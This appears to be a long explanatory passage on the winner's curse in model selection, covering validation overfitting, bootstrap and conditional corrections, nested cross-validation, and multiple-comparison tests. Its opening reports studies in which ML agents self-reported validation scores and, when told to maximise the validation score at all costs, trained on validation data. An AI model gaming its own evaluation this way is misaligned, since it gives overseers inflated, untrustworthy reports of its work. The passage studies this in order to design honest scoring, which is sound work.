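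Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tried to find the cause. They ran agents for up to 72 hours on 30 of the competitions and measured the percentile each result would have reached on the human leaderboard. In one version, the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. In the other, the researchers split the data once and hid the validation labels from the agents. A separate program scored every candidate on one part of the held-back data, and the researchers reserved another part for the final choice.

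With self-reported scores, agents averaged the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72, so two more days of searching did not help. With fixed, hidden scoring, they averaged the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72. These averages are 15.0 and 19.7 points higher than with self-reported scores, although the paper's text gives gains of 13.0 and 18.4. Choosing the best result by test score would have added only about 4 more points.

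The researchers concluded that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier decline, and that the agents had not memorised the validation data. Their best evidence is that choosing the final model on the data used for searching worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data. But the new procedure fixed the splits, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Bugs caused some of the bad scores. In one case, faulty evaluation code gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data, so the search could make no further progress.

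Agents with reliable scoring and large validation sets overfit much less. Bertran and colleagues had Claude agents search for good models on eight datasets, each with at least 5,000 validation cases. In runs of up to several hundred steps, validation and holdout performance stayed close. In separate runs on the five classification datasets, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, and the gaps between validation and holdout performance were 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points.

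The researchers then gave the agents the validation cases themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. Some agents trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 points where the validation score had improved, it was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

They also tested whether a gain was real by asking a new agent to reproduce it from only the training data and a 128-token description (about a paragraph). The new agent failed at all 38 overfitted points and at only 6 of the other 64. The test is therefore a useful check on an automated search, though they tried it on overfitting they had deliberately provoked.

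Other measurements are harder to interpret. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that validation scores identified the solution that did better on test data only 72.2% of the time. Without knowing how far apart the solutions were, a reader can't tell how much worse the wrongly chosen ones were. In its main comparison, *FML-bench* (2026) gives the absolute difference between validation and test improvements, which would be above zero even without overfitting because two noisy scores rarely agree exactly. The signed difference, which the paper also defines, shows whether validation scores are systematically too high.

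### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model, and AI companies compete for the top places. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the one they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

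To show that noise alone could raise a submitter's best score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the effect of testing more variants, but the paper's figures conflict. The gain is about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the simulation section.

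LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said the paper's simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose arbitrary spread determined the result. LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The response also said that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping intervals, that any company could test several variants, and that new votes after release would remove the bias. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the paper's simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help companies find their best model.

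The published ratings of the identical copies had margins of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10 if these are 95% intervals. By this rough calculation, the best of 27 equally good variants would be overrated by about 20 points on average. That is more than the 17 points that separated the identical copies, but less than in the paper's simulation. It is also more than LMArena's estimate, which may be based on more votes per variant.

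New votes reduce this bias, but only gradually if the rating gives every vote equal weight. An 11-point bias from 3,000 votes would fall to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000.

In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the released model. The developer Simon Willison objected that this missed the main issue, because companies could still test dozens of versions, release the highest scorer and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. LMArena kept private testing but said that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

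## Getting an honest score for the winner

New votes reduce the bias on a leaderboard because they had no influence on which model the company released. Likewise, in any search, the winner's score is unbiased when it comes from cases that were not used to choose it. The main methods differ in how they obtain such cases and how much computing they take. A researcher who has only the scores can use McLatchie and Vehtari's correction, which estimates the bias from the spread of the scores.

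### A test set opened once

The simplest method is to score only the winner on test data set aside at random before the search, and to report that score with an ordinary confidence interval. In the example of 1,000 candidates that each have a true accuracy of 0.80, the winner scores about 0.829 on the validation cases, but its score on a fresh test set will average 0.80.

The size of the test set depends on how precise the reported score has to be. For a 95% interval of plus or minus d, the number of cases is

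n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

At an accuracy of 0.80, a margin of 0.03 requires 683 test cases, 0.02 requires 1,537 and 0.01 requires 6,147. The formula doesn't depend on the number of candidates searched, so a test set large enough for ten candidates is large enough for 10,000.

The method also allows any kind of search. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the ordinary interval is valid even after an improvised exploration that nobody wrote down. But the test cases must be independent of the others. If a student took two courses and appears in both the validation and the test data, a model that predicted her well by chance in one will probably do so in the other, so the researcher should split by student. Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, note that splitting may not be possible when observations depend on each other in time or space.

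The drawback of a separate test set is that its cases can't help with training or choosing. Suppose a researcher has only 2,000 held-back cases and uses half for validation and half for testing. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.01, the winner's true accuracy falls from about 0.824 to 0.820, because the choice is noisier with fewer validation cases. The test score has a margin of error of about 0.024. Giving up 0.004 of accuracy for an honest score is often worthwhile, but less so with only a few hundred cases in total. A test set of 100 cases has a margin of error of about 0.08.

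After recording the test score, the researcher can retrain the winning candidate on all the data, including the test cases. Most algorithms do slightly better with more data, so the reported score will then tend to be a little too low.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets every case serve as a test case in turn. With five outer and five inner folds, the steps are:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
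2. Run the whole search on the other four, using five-fold cross-validation to score every candidate, and pick the highest.
3. Train that candidate on all four outer folds and score it on the one set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the five scores.

With 1,000 candidates, each outer fold needs 1,000 × 5 fits, so the search takes 25,000 fits, compared with 5,000 for plain cross-validation. At a minute per fit on one machine, that is about 17 days instead of three and a half. Step 3 adds five fits. Getting a final model takes another 5,000 fits to run plain cross-validation on all the data and one to train the winner on all of it, for a total of 30,006. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, reduce this by using the four remaining outer folds as the inner folds. With K folds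 and C candidates, the total is then K²C + K + 1 fits, or 25,006 here, including the final model.

The five searches can pick different winners, so the average score measures the selection procedure (searching these 1,000 candidates this way and training the winner) rather than one fixed model. It usually underestimates the final model's performance slightly, because each outer model trains on only 80% of the data.

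Nested cross-validation gives too high a score when part of the search happens outside the loop. For example, if the researcher first uses all the data to pick the 20 features that best predict dropout, the outer folds have already influenced the choice. The score is also too high if the researcher runs nested cross-validation on several procedures and reports the highest result.

Nested cross-validation is often unnecessary when the only aim is to choose a model. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared it with plain cross-validation on 115 datasets, each split in half six times. When choosing among the three algorithms that ranked best overall, the two methods picked the same one 71% of the time, against 33% by chance. With 12 algorithms they agreed 62% of the time, against 8% by chance. When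 the choices differed, the difference in accuracy on the other half of the data was usually small. On average it was 0.004 below the threshold under which Wainer and Cawley considered a difference irrelevant for that dataset.

That threshold was the difference between the nested estimate and the accuracy on the other half. The result therefore shows that the loss from choosing with plain cross-validation was smaller than the error in the estimates. That loss could still matter to a user.

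The result also depends on the algorithms, each of which had at most three hyperparameters. Plain cross-validation favours algorithms with more hyperparameters, since they have more chances to score well by luck. Gradient boosting, which had the most, ranked first on average under plain cross-validation but third under nested cross-validation. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple and a flexible version of one method, an extreme case because the flexible version, a support vector machine, had a separate hyperparameter for every feature. Nested cross-validation found the simple version significantly better on 7 of 13 datasets and worse on only one.

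Wainer and Cawley therefore limit their advice to people who want a good model for one problem, not scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. The advice also doesn't cover the reported score. Plain cross-validation can pick the right model and still overstate its accuracy, so a researcher who uses it to choose a model needs another method to estimate the winner's accuracy.

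### Correcting the score without retraining

Researchers who store every candidate's predictions for the left-out cases in plain cross-validation can use them to correct the winner's score without training any more models.

*A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2009) proposed an early version of this correction. In each fold, it subtracts the lowest error of any candidate from the winner's error. The average of these gaps estimates the bias and is added to the winner's cross-validated error. One example used the activity of 4,718 genes to tell tumours from healthy tissue, with half of the 128 samples for training. The best setting had a cross-validated error of 4.7%. The correction added 2.7 points, giving 7.4%, and the error on the other half was 8%.

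The correction needs reasonably large folds. When 40 cases are split into ten folds of four, one of many candidates will often get all four cases in a fold right by luck. In simulations of this size where the features carried no information, the corrected error of a nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 57.7%, although the true error was 50%. Tsamardinos and colleagues show that when each fold is a single case, and at least one candidate gets each case right, the correction doubles the winner's error, so an error of 70% becomes 140%.

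Their own method, bootstrap bias correction, doesn't depend on the size of the folds. A bootstrap sample is a random draw of cases with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. The stored predictions form a table with a row for each case and a column for each candidate:

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement. On average this includes about 63% of the cases.
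2. Pick the candidate with the highest score on the drawn rows.
3. Score that candidate on the rows that were not drawn.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times. The average is the corrected score, and the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval.

Each repetition simulates choosing a winner and then testing it on new cases. For 1,000 candidates and 2,000 cases, the 1,000 repetitions take about two billion simple operations, which a computer can do in seconds or minutes. If every candidate has a true accuracy of 0.80, the corrected score averages 0.80.

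When the candidates differ in true accuracy, the corrected score tends to be a little too low, because drawing with replacement makes the choice in step 2 as noisy as a choice based on half as many cases. In the variation where true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.01, the corrected score averages about 0.820, while the actual winner's true accuracy averages 0.824.

Tsamardinos and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 candidates. Plain cross-validation overstated accuracy by up to 0.17, and nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. Bootstrap correction gave slightly lower scores than nested cross-validation, by 0.013 on average and by 0.034 with 20 cases. The researchers suggest repeating plain cross-validation with new folds instead of nesting it. Ten repetitions with ten folds take about as much computing as nested cross-validation.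 With at least 40 cases, the repetitions led to a better model on most of the nine real datasets.

The researcher can save more computing by dropping weak candidates early. After each fold, Tsamardinos and colleagues stop training any candidate that loses to the current leader in more than 99% of bootstrap samples. With 500 cases, this typically cut the number of fits by a factor of two to five, with little or no loss in the final model's performance. With 100 cases or fewer, the final model sometimes performed noticeably worse, by about 9% in the worst case, because the first folds held too few predictions to judge the candidates well.

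*Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2024) tested the intervals on 11 real datasets with 766 candidates each. It used one-sided 95% intervals, which give only a lower limit for the AUC. The bootstrap-corrected intervals contained the true value 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. An ordinary bootstrap of the winner's predictions alone, which ignores the selection, did so only 28% to 90% of the time. A faster version of the correction, which resamples whole folds instead of cases, did almost as well as the original. Three of the four authors work for JADBio, which sells the automated modelling software used in the experiments.

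Paraschakis and colleagues tested only small samples, partly because earlier simulations had found a bias below 1% with 1,000 cases, however many candidates there were. The bias is that small only when the candidates differ a lot. In those simulations the true accuracies had standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.12, so few candidates were close to the best. With a standard deviation of 0.07 and 1,000 cases, the formula for candidates that really differ gives a bias of about 0.007, which agrees with the simulations. For 1,000 equally good candidates, the bias is 0.029 even with 2,000 cases.

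For AUC, the method also pools predictions from models trained on different folds, so their probabilities have to be on the same scale. It also assumes that the researcher fixed the list of candidates in advance. Bayesian optimisation chooses later settings using scores from all the cases, so the rows left out in step 3 have already influenced that list. Paraschakis and colleagues say the size of the resulting bias is unclear. Nested cross-validation avoids this problem because it reruns the search inside each outer fold.

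### Confidence intervals that allow for the selection

Another option is to keep the winner's validation score and widen its interval. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate equally among the candidates. With 1,000 candidates and a 95% interval, each candidate's interval may miss its true value 0.005% of the time, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 4.06. All 1,000 intervals then contain their true values at least 95% of the time, so the winner's interval does too, whichever candidate wins. This holds no matter how strongly the candidates' errors are correlated, but the list of candidates has to be fixed in advance.

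In the example, the winner's interval becomes 0.829 ± 0.034, or 0.795 to 0.863, which contains the true accuracy of 0.80. The interval is valid, but it is wide and still centred on the inflated score. Matching the width of an ordinary interval would take 4.3 times as many validation cases. Choosing the winner on half of the 2,000 cases and testing it on the other half gives a margin of only 0.025.

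Zrnic and Jordan cite a result that a slightly smaller multiplier, 3.89, is enough if the candidates' errors are independent. Errors are rarely independent when the candidates are scored on the same cases.

Bonferroni charges the same price for a hopeless candidate as for a close rival. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose the zoom correction, which charges almost nothing for candidates that are far behind. A candidate that had no realistic chance of winning can't have contributed to the bias. A simple version for the lower end of the interval starts with the worst candidate:

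1. Compute the Bonferroni margin for all the candidates.
2. If the worst candidate is more than four margins behind the winner, drop it and subtract a small amount from the permitted error rate, to cover the chance that dropping it was a mistake.
3. Recompute the margin for the remaining candidates and repeat until the worst one left is within four margins.

The procedure for the upper end is similar but excludes candidates that are more than two margins behind. The interval can therefore extend further below the winner's score than above it, which makes sense because the score is more likely to be too high than too low.

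Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 candidates score 0.20 below the winner and nine score close to it. The zoom correction drops the 990 with almost no penalty, and the multiplier falls from 4.06 to 2.81, the Bonferroni value for ten candidates. If all 999 other candidates were that far behind, the multiplier would fall to 1.96, which gives the ordinary interval. The correction doesn't help when all the candidates are equally good. The lowest of the 1,000 scores is then about 0.771, only 0.058 below the winner, so no candidates are dropped and the result is the Bonferroni interval.

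The same calculation gives a set of candidates that probably includes the best one. On Chatbot Arena data, Zrnic and Fithian found that the set of language models that could have the highest true win rate contained nine models with the Bonferroni correction and six with the zoom correction. If 1,000 candidates were equally good, the set would contain all of them.

Both methods are correct on average over all the candidates that might have won. Neufeld and colleagues argue that an interval should also be correct for the particular candidate that did win. In their simulated pool with one much better candidate, Bonferroni intervals with a 90% target contained the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall. When the wrong candidate won, they did so only 81.1% of the time, so the researcher would be overconfident after a bad choice.

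Conditional inference corrects for this by treating the winner's score as a draw from a normal curve cut off at the runner-up's score, since a lower score would not have won. The interval contains every true accuracy for which the observed score would be neither unusually high nor unusually low under the cut-off curve. If the winner is far ahead, the cut-off removes almost nothing and the interval is close to the ordinary one. If the runner-up is close, the winner's score is just above the cut-off, where even a much weaker model would have scored if it had won, so the interval extends far down. Among 1,000 equally good candidates, the top two are typically about five cases apart. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.72 to 0.84, nearly twice the width of the Bonferroni interval.

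Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, shorten these intervals by drawing the winner at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with the score. Either of two nearly tied candidates can then win, so a narrow lead matters less. The researcher sets a limit on the expected loss in score. With a limit of 0.1 standard deviations of the scores, the average loss in the 1,000-candidate example would be at most 0.001.

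In their example with normally distributed scores, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs. The zoom correction's intervals were also longer and did not reach the target for the particular candidates selected. Splitting the data in half gave intervals about as long as theirs but led to worse choices. The researcher has to accept whichever model is drawn, because going back to the top scorer afterwards would void the guarantee.

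### Looking at the test set more than once

A test set loses its value when people use its scores to decide what to try next. Suppose the outcomes are coin tosses, so no model can expect to be right more than 50% of the time on new data. A contestant submits 200 random guesses for 2,000 test cases and sees the score of each. The best guess will score about 53%. The contestant then reverses every guess that scored below 50% and submits the majority vote of all 200. The vote will score about 60% on the test set, because each score gave the contestant a little information about the answers, but it will still score about 50% on new data.

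*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that for k models fixed in advance and n test cases, the largest error grows only as √(log k / n). When each submission can depend on earlier scores, the error of a leaderboard like Kaggle's can grow as √k. The paper proposes an alternative, also called the Ladder, that reveals less. If a new submission beats the contestant's best score so far by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old best score again. With a margin of 0.01, a contestant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many models they submit.

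With k submissions and n test cases, the largest error under the Ladder grows only as the cube root of log k / n, but the guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 2,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, the best choice of margin guarantees only an error below about 0.28. The Ladder has done better in practice. When Blum and Hardt attacked the leaderboard with submissions designed to inflate their score, a version that sets its own margin showed only a small bias, while the accuracy of Kaggle's method fell quickly. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder's ranking was very close to Kaggle's. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the agents told only whether a model beat the best so far, which is similar to the Ladder's feedback, overfitted little.

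A contestant can get around the limit by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also gives no score for a submission that doesn't improve on the best so far, so it doesn't suit a researcher who wants to know how much worse the other candidates are.

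The reusable holdout handles more general questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which lets the researcher use the held-back data only through its answers. For each question, such as how accurate a new model is, it compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. After a fixed number of such noisy answers, it stops answering questions.

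A search that keeps overfitting therefore uses up the budget quickly. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. Both tools are most useful when many people or agents share one test set. A researcher working alone can more easily keep a second test set untouched until the end.

| Data and budget | Method | Extra cost |
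|---|---|---|
| Thousands of cases to spare, any kind of search | Test set opened once | Cases lost to training and choosing |
| Hundreds of cases, fast training | Nested cross-validation | About five times the fits, plus the final search |
| Hundreds of cases, slow training, fixed list of candidates | Bootstrap correction | Storing every prediction |
| Only validation scores left, fixed list of candidates | Bonferroni or zoom interval | A wide interval if the candidates are close |
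| Only validation scores left, one clear winner | Conditional interval | Very wide if the lead is small |
| Many people or agents scoring models on the same data | Ladder or reusable holdout, with a separate final test set | Less feedback during the search |

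## Testing many differences with p-values

An unbiased score for the best-scoring model doesn't show whether it is better than the other candidates. Researchers who check this usually run a significance test on the difference between two scores. Gardner and Brooks surveyed 86 papers on predictive models in MOOCs and found that more than half used no statistical test of model performance. Another 5% used paired t-tests, which produce too many false positives when the scores come from cross-validation.

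### Comparing two models

McNemar's test compares two trained models on the same test cases. It uses only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally accurate, each should win about half of these. With b cases that only model A gets right and c that only model B gets right, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

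In the example of 1,000 candidates, each with a true accuracy of 0.80, the winner gets about 1,658 of the 2,000 validation cases right. Suppose the researcher tests it against a typical candidate that gets 1,600 right. If their errors are independent, the winner alone is right on about 332 cases and the other candidate alone on about 274. The statistic is 57² / 606, or about 5.4, and the p-value is 0.02. The winner looks significantly better than an equally good model because the test assumes the researcher picked the pair before seeing any scores.

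McNemar's test also takes the two models as given. To compare learning algorithms, a researcher has to allow for the fact that other training data would have produced other models. Cross-validation seems to offer this, since it trains each algorithm several times. The paired t-test subtracts one algorithm's score from the other's in each fold and computes

t = x̄ / √( σ̂² / n )

where x̄ is the mean of the n differences and σ̂² is their variance.

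This formula is correct only if the differences are independent, and differences between cross-validated scores are not. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that the training sets overlap. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two of them share eight of their nine folds. The ten results are therefore more alike than results from ten separate samples would be, so their spread understates the real uncertainty and t is too large.

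Dietterich measured how often statistical tests report a false difference by simulating two algorithms with the same overall error rate, each weaker on a different half of the population. The t-test on ten-fold cross-validation reported a difference somewhat too often, and the t-test on repeated random splits did so often enough that he advised researchers never to use it. He recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that can run only once. For those that can run ten times, he recommended a new test based on five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation, in which the two training sets of each repetition don't overlap.

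Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, kept the t-test and corrected its variance. Suppose every pair of differences has correlation ρ. The average of n such differences then has a variance of σ̂² × (1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)), on average, instead of σ̂²/n. The researcher can't estimate ρ reliably from the scores, so Nadeau and Bengio approximate it. If a model's error on a case depended only on the case and on the size of the training set, ρ would equal the share of the data used for testing. Putting that into the formula gives the corrected t-test:

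t = x̄ / √( σ̂² × (1/n + n_te/n_tr) )

where n_te and n_tr are the numbers of test and training cases in each split. The researcher compares t with a Student distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017) compares naive Bayes with a related algorithm, AODE, using ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. On one dataset, naive Bayes was 1.94 percentage points less accurate on average, and the 100 differences had a standard deviation of 1.58 points. The ordinary formula gives t = −12.3, while the corrected one gives t = −3.52 and a p-value of 0.00065. The correction makes the standard error 3.5 times as large, but the difference is still significant.

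Under the correction, repeating cross-validation can reduce the standard error only so far, because more repetitions shrink 1/n but leave n_te/n_tr unchanged. With ten folds that ratio is 1/9, so the standard error can't fall below a third of σ̂ however often the researcher reshuffles the same students. In simulations by Nadeau and Bengio, on 500 samples of 300 cases each, the corrected test's false-positive rate was close to the intended 10% or slightly below it, and going beyond 15 splits added little power. But the correction is a rule of thumb, and it is too lenient if the true correlation is higher than the assumed one. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for random splits, and other researchers later applied it to k-fold cross-validation.

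### How false claims accumulate

A test at the 5% level wrongly reports a difference between two equally good models 5% of the time. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one such mistake among all the comparisons made. For m independent tests of equally good models, it is

1 − 0.95^m

With 10 independent tests at the 0.05 level between equally good candidates, the chance of at least one false claim is 0.40. The same calculation for the 4,560 pairs among 96 candidates gives a chance below one in 10^100 of making no false claims. Each candidate appears in 95 pairs, so the tests aren't independent and the true probability differs. The expected number of false claims doesn't depend on independence. It is 4,560 × 0.05 = 228 for 96 equally good candidates and about 25,000 for 1,000.

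The Bonferroni correction works for tests as it does for intervals. With 4,560 pairs, a p-value has to be below 0.05/4,560, or about 0.000011, to count as significant. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never makes fewer discoveries. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. At the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, the researcher stops and declares that comparison and all later ones not significant.

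The false discovery rate, a looser target, is the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. A researcher who accepts 5% and reports 1,000 differences should expect up to about 50 of them to be wrong. In Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 procedure, the researcher sorts the p-values in the same way, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and declares the first i comparisons significant.

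An experiment in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) shows how the three differ. Demšar compared the decision-tree algorithm C4.5 with three versions in which cross-validation had chosen one or both of two settings.

| C4.5 compared with | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings tuned | 0.016 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
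| Minimum leaf size tuned | 0.019 | 0.0167 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Pruning confidence tuned | 0.607 | 0.0167 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under the Bonferroni correction, only the version with both settings tuned is significantly better. Under the other two procedures, the version with only the leaf size tuned is also significantly better.

The corrections differ much more with thousands of comparisons. If 1,000 of the 4,560 pairs pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the threshold is 0.011, about a thousand times the Bonferroni one. But the 5% limit on false discoveries applies to the whole list of significant pairs, so the few claims that involve the winner can be wrong more often than the rest. The standard guarantee also requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence. A version that allows any kind of dependence divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 9 for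 4,560 comparisons. Demšar considers the false discovery rate less suitable for comparing algorithms because the researcher has to decide what rate is acceptable.

Strict control makes real differences hard to detect. With 1,000 candidates and 2,000 validation cases, two models with independent errors must differ by about 0.067 in accuracy to pass Bonferroni for all 499,500 pairs. The highest and lowest of 1,000 equally good candidates typically differ by 0.058, so the correction usually rules out differences due to chance, but it would also miss a real difference of 0.03. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the required difference falls to 0.030.

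A researcher can reduce the number of comparisons by naming a reference model in advance, such as a published baseline, and testing the other models only against that. For 96 candidates, this takes 95 tests instead of 4,560. The winner can't serve as the reference model, because any of the 96 could have won.

### Ranking models across many datasets

Researchers often want to know which algorithm does best across many datasets, such as data from different courses. Each dataset then supplies one independent observation, so the overlap between training sets no longer distorts the test. Demšar recommends comparing the algorithms' ranks instead of averaging their raw scores, because an accuracy of 0.80 may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another.

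The Friedman test begins by ranking the k models on each of the N datasets, with 1 for the best. If all the models are equally good, their average ranks R₁, …, R_k should all be close to (k + 1)/2. The test measures how far they depart from this:

χ²_F = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)² / 4 ]

Because this statistic is too cautious, Demšar recommends converting it:

F_F = (N − 1) χ²_F / ( N(k − 1) − χ²_F )

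and comparing the result with an F distribution with k − 1 and (k − 1)(N − 1) degrees of freedom.

If the test shows that some models differ, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs responsible. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q × √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two average ranks when every ordering of the models is equally likely. The multiplier q corrects for comparing every pair of models and grows with k. At the 5% level it is 1.96 for two models, 2.57 for four and 3.16 for ten.

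Demšar ran the four versions of C4.5 on 14 datasets. Their average ranks were 3.14 for the untuned version, 2.89 with pruning confidence tuned, 2.00 with leaf size tuned and 1.96 with both tuned. The Friedman test rejected the hypothesis that all four perform equally, since F_F was 3.69 and the critical value was 2.85. The Nemenyi test, however, found no significant difference between any pair, because the best and worst versions were only 1.18 apart and the critical difference was 1.25.

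With 96 models and 48 datasets, the square root is 5.69 and q is about 4.29, so the critical difference is 24.4 ranks. A model with an average rank of 10 would be statistically indistinguishable from one with an average rank of 34. The value of q must be the one for 96 models; using the value for 48, the number of datasets, would give a critical difference of 22.6. Halving the critical difference would take 192 datasets. With 1,000 models on 48 datasets, the critical difference would be roughly 300 ranks.

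This is a reason to tune models before testing them. Gardner and Brooks compared eight models, two algorithms on each of four feature sets, across 31 runs of MOOCs. They chose the hyperparameters beforehand on a fifth of the runs, because testing every setting would have made real differences harder to detect. With eight models and 31 datasets, the critical difference is only about 1.9 ranks. Features from click logs predicted dropout significantly better than features from forums or assignments, which did not differ significantly from each other. But the 31 runs came from only five courses, and two runs of the same course are probably not as independent as the test requires.

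### The verdict on two models can depend on the others

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, object that the Nemenyi test's result for models A and B depends on which other models are in the pool. In one of their examples, B scores 80 and A scores 50 on ten datasets, and the scores are reversed on ten more. Compared alone, the two are tied and the p-value is 1. When three more models are added, all three fall between A and B on the first ten datasets, so B is four places ahead of A. On the other ten, none does, so A is only one place ahead of B. B's average lead is now 1.5 places, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference between A and B is significant under the Nemenyi test.

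Including other models in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two models. In a simulation with 20 datasets, model B was better than model A, and a test on those two alone detected this 94% of the time. When the pool also included three models far better than both, the mean-ranks test detected it less than 5% of the time. A and B almost always took the last two places, so their ranks could differ by only one, but the test's formula is based on ranks that range over all five places.

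This happens with real models too. Benavoli and colleagues scored seven classifiers on 54 datasets and compared naive Bayes with a variant called hidden naive Bayes. They tested the pair in pools of four, each with two of the other five classifiers. The difference between the pair was significant in seven of the ten possible pools.

Hyperparameter searches are especially prone to this problem. If a researcher enters a new algorithm and several weaker versions of it, the weaker versions rank between the new algorithm and its rival on datasets where the new algorithm wins, and behind both on datasets where the rival wins. Adding more weaker versions therefore increases the new algorithm's lead in average rank.

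Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of models using only that pair's scores, then correcting for the number of pairs. The sign test counts the datasets on which each model wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the differences. It ranks the differences by absolute size and sums the ranks separately for the datasets that each model won. Demšar compared untuned C4.5 with a version that had a tuned leaf size on 14 datasets, and the sums were 93 and 12. The difference was significant at the 5% level, which for 14 datasets requires the smaller sum to be 21 or less. The Wilcoxon test is more powerful than the sign test but assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

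The size of the pool still matters after this change because it sets the corrected threshold, and a large pool can make significance impossible. With 14 datasets, the smallest p-value the Wilcoxon test can produce is 2/2¹⁴, or 0.00012. This is above the Bonferroni threshold for the 4,560 pairs among 96 models, so no pair could pass even if one model won on every dataset. At least 18 datasets would be necessary. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes less conservative corrections for comparing all pairs. Some of these use the fact that if A and B differ, a third model can't be equal to both.

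### Confidence sets for the best model

Most researchers want to know which candidates could be the best. A confidence set answers this question and requires correcting for fewer comparisons than testing every pair. A simple way to build one is to test each candidate against all the others and drop it if any of them is significantly better. With k candidates, only the k − 1 comparisons that involve the truly best one can wrongly remove it, so each one-sided test can use a level of 0.05/(k − 1). With 1,000 candidates, a difference must exceed 3.89 standard errors to be significant, compared with 5.33 when testing all pairs.

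In the 1,000-candidate example with independent errors, this drops any candidate that scores more than 0.049 below the winner. If all the candidates have a true accuracy of 0.80, it removes fewer than 20 of them on average. In the variation where true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.01, it removes about a third, leaving more than 600 that could be the best. So many remain because 2,000 cases provide little information about which of such similar candidates is best.

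The best-known method is the model confidence set, which the economists Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011 for comparing forecasts:

1. Start with all the candidates and test whether they are all equally good.
2. If the test rejects this, remove the candidate that does worst relative to the others.
3. Repeat with the remaining candidates until the test no longer rejects. Those left are the model confidence set.

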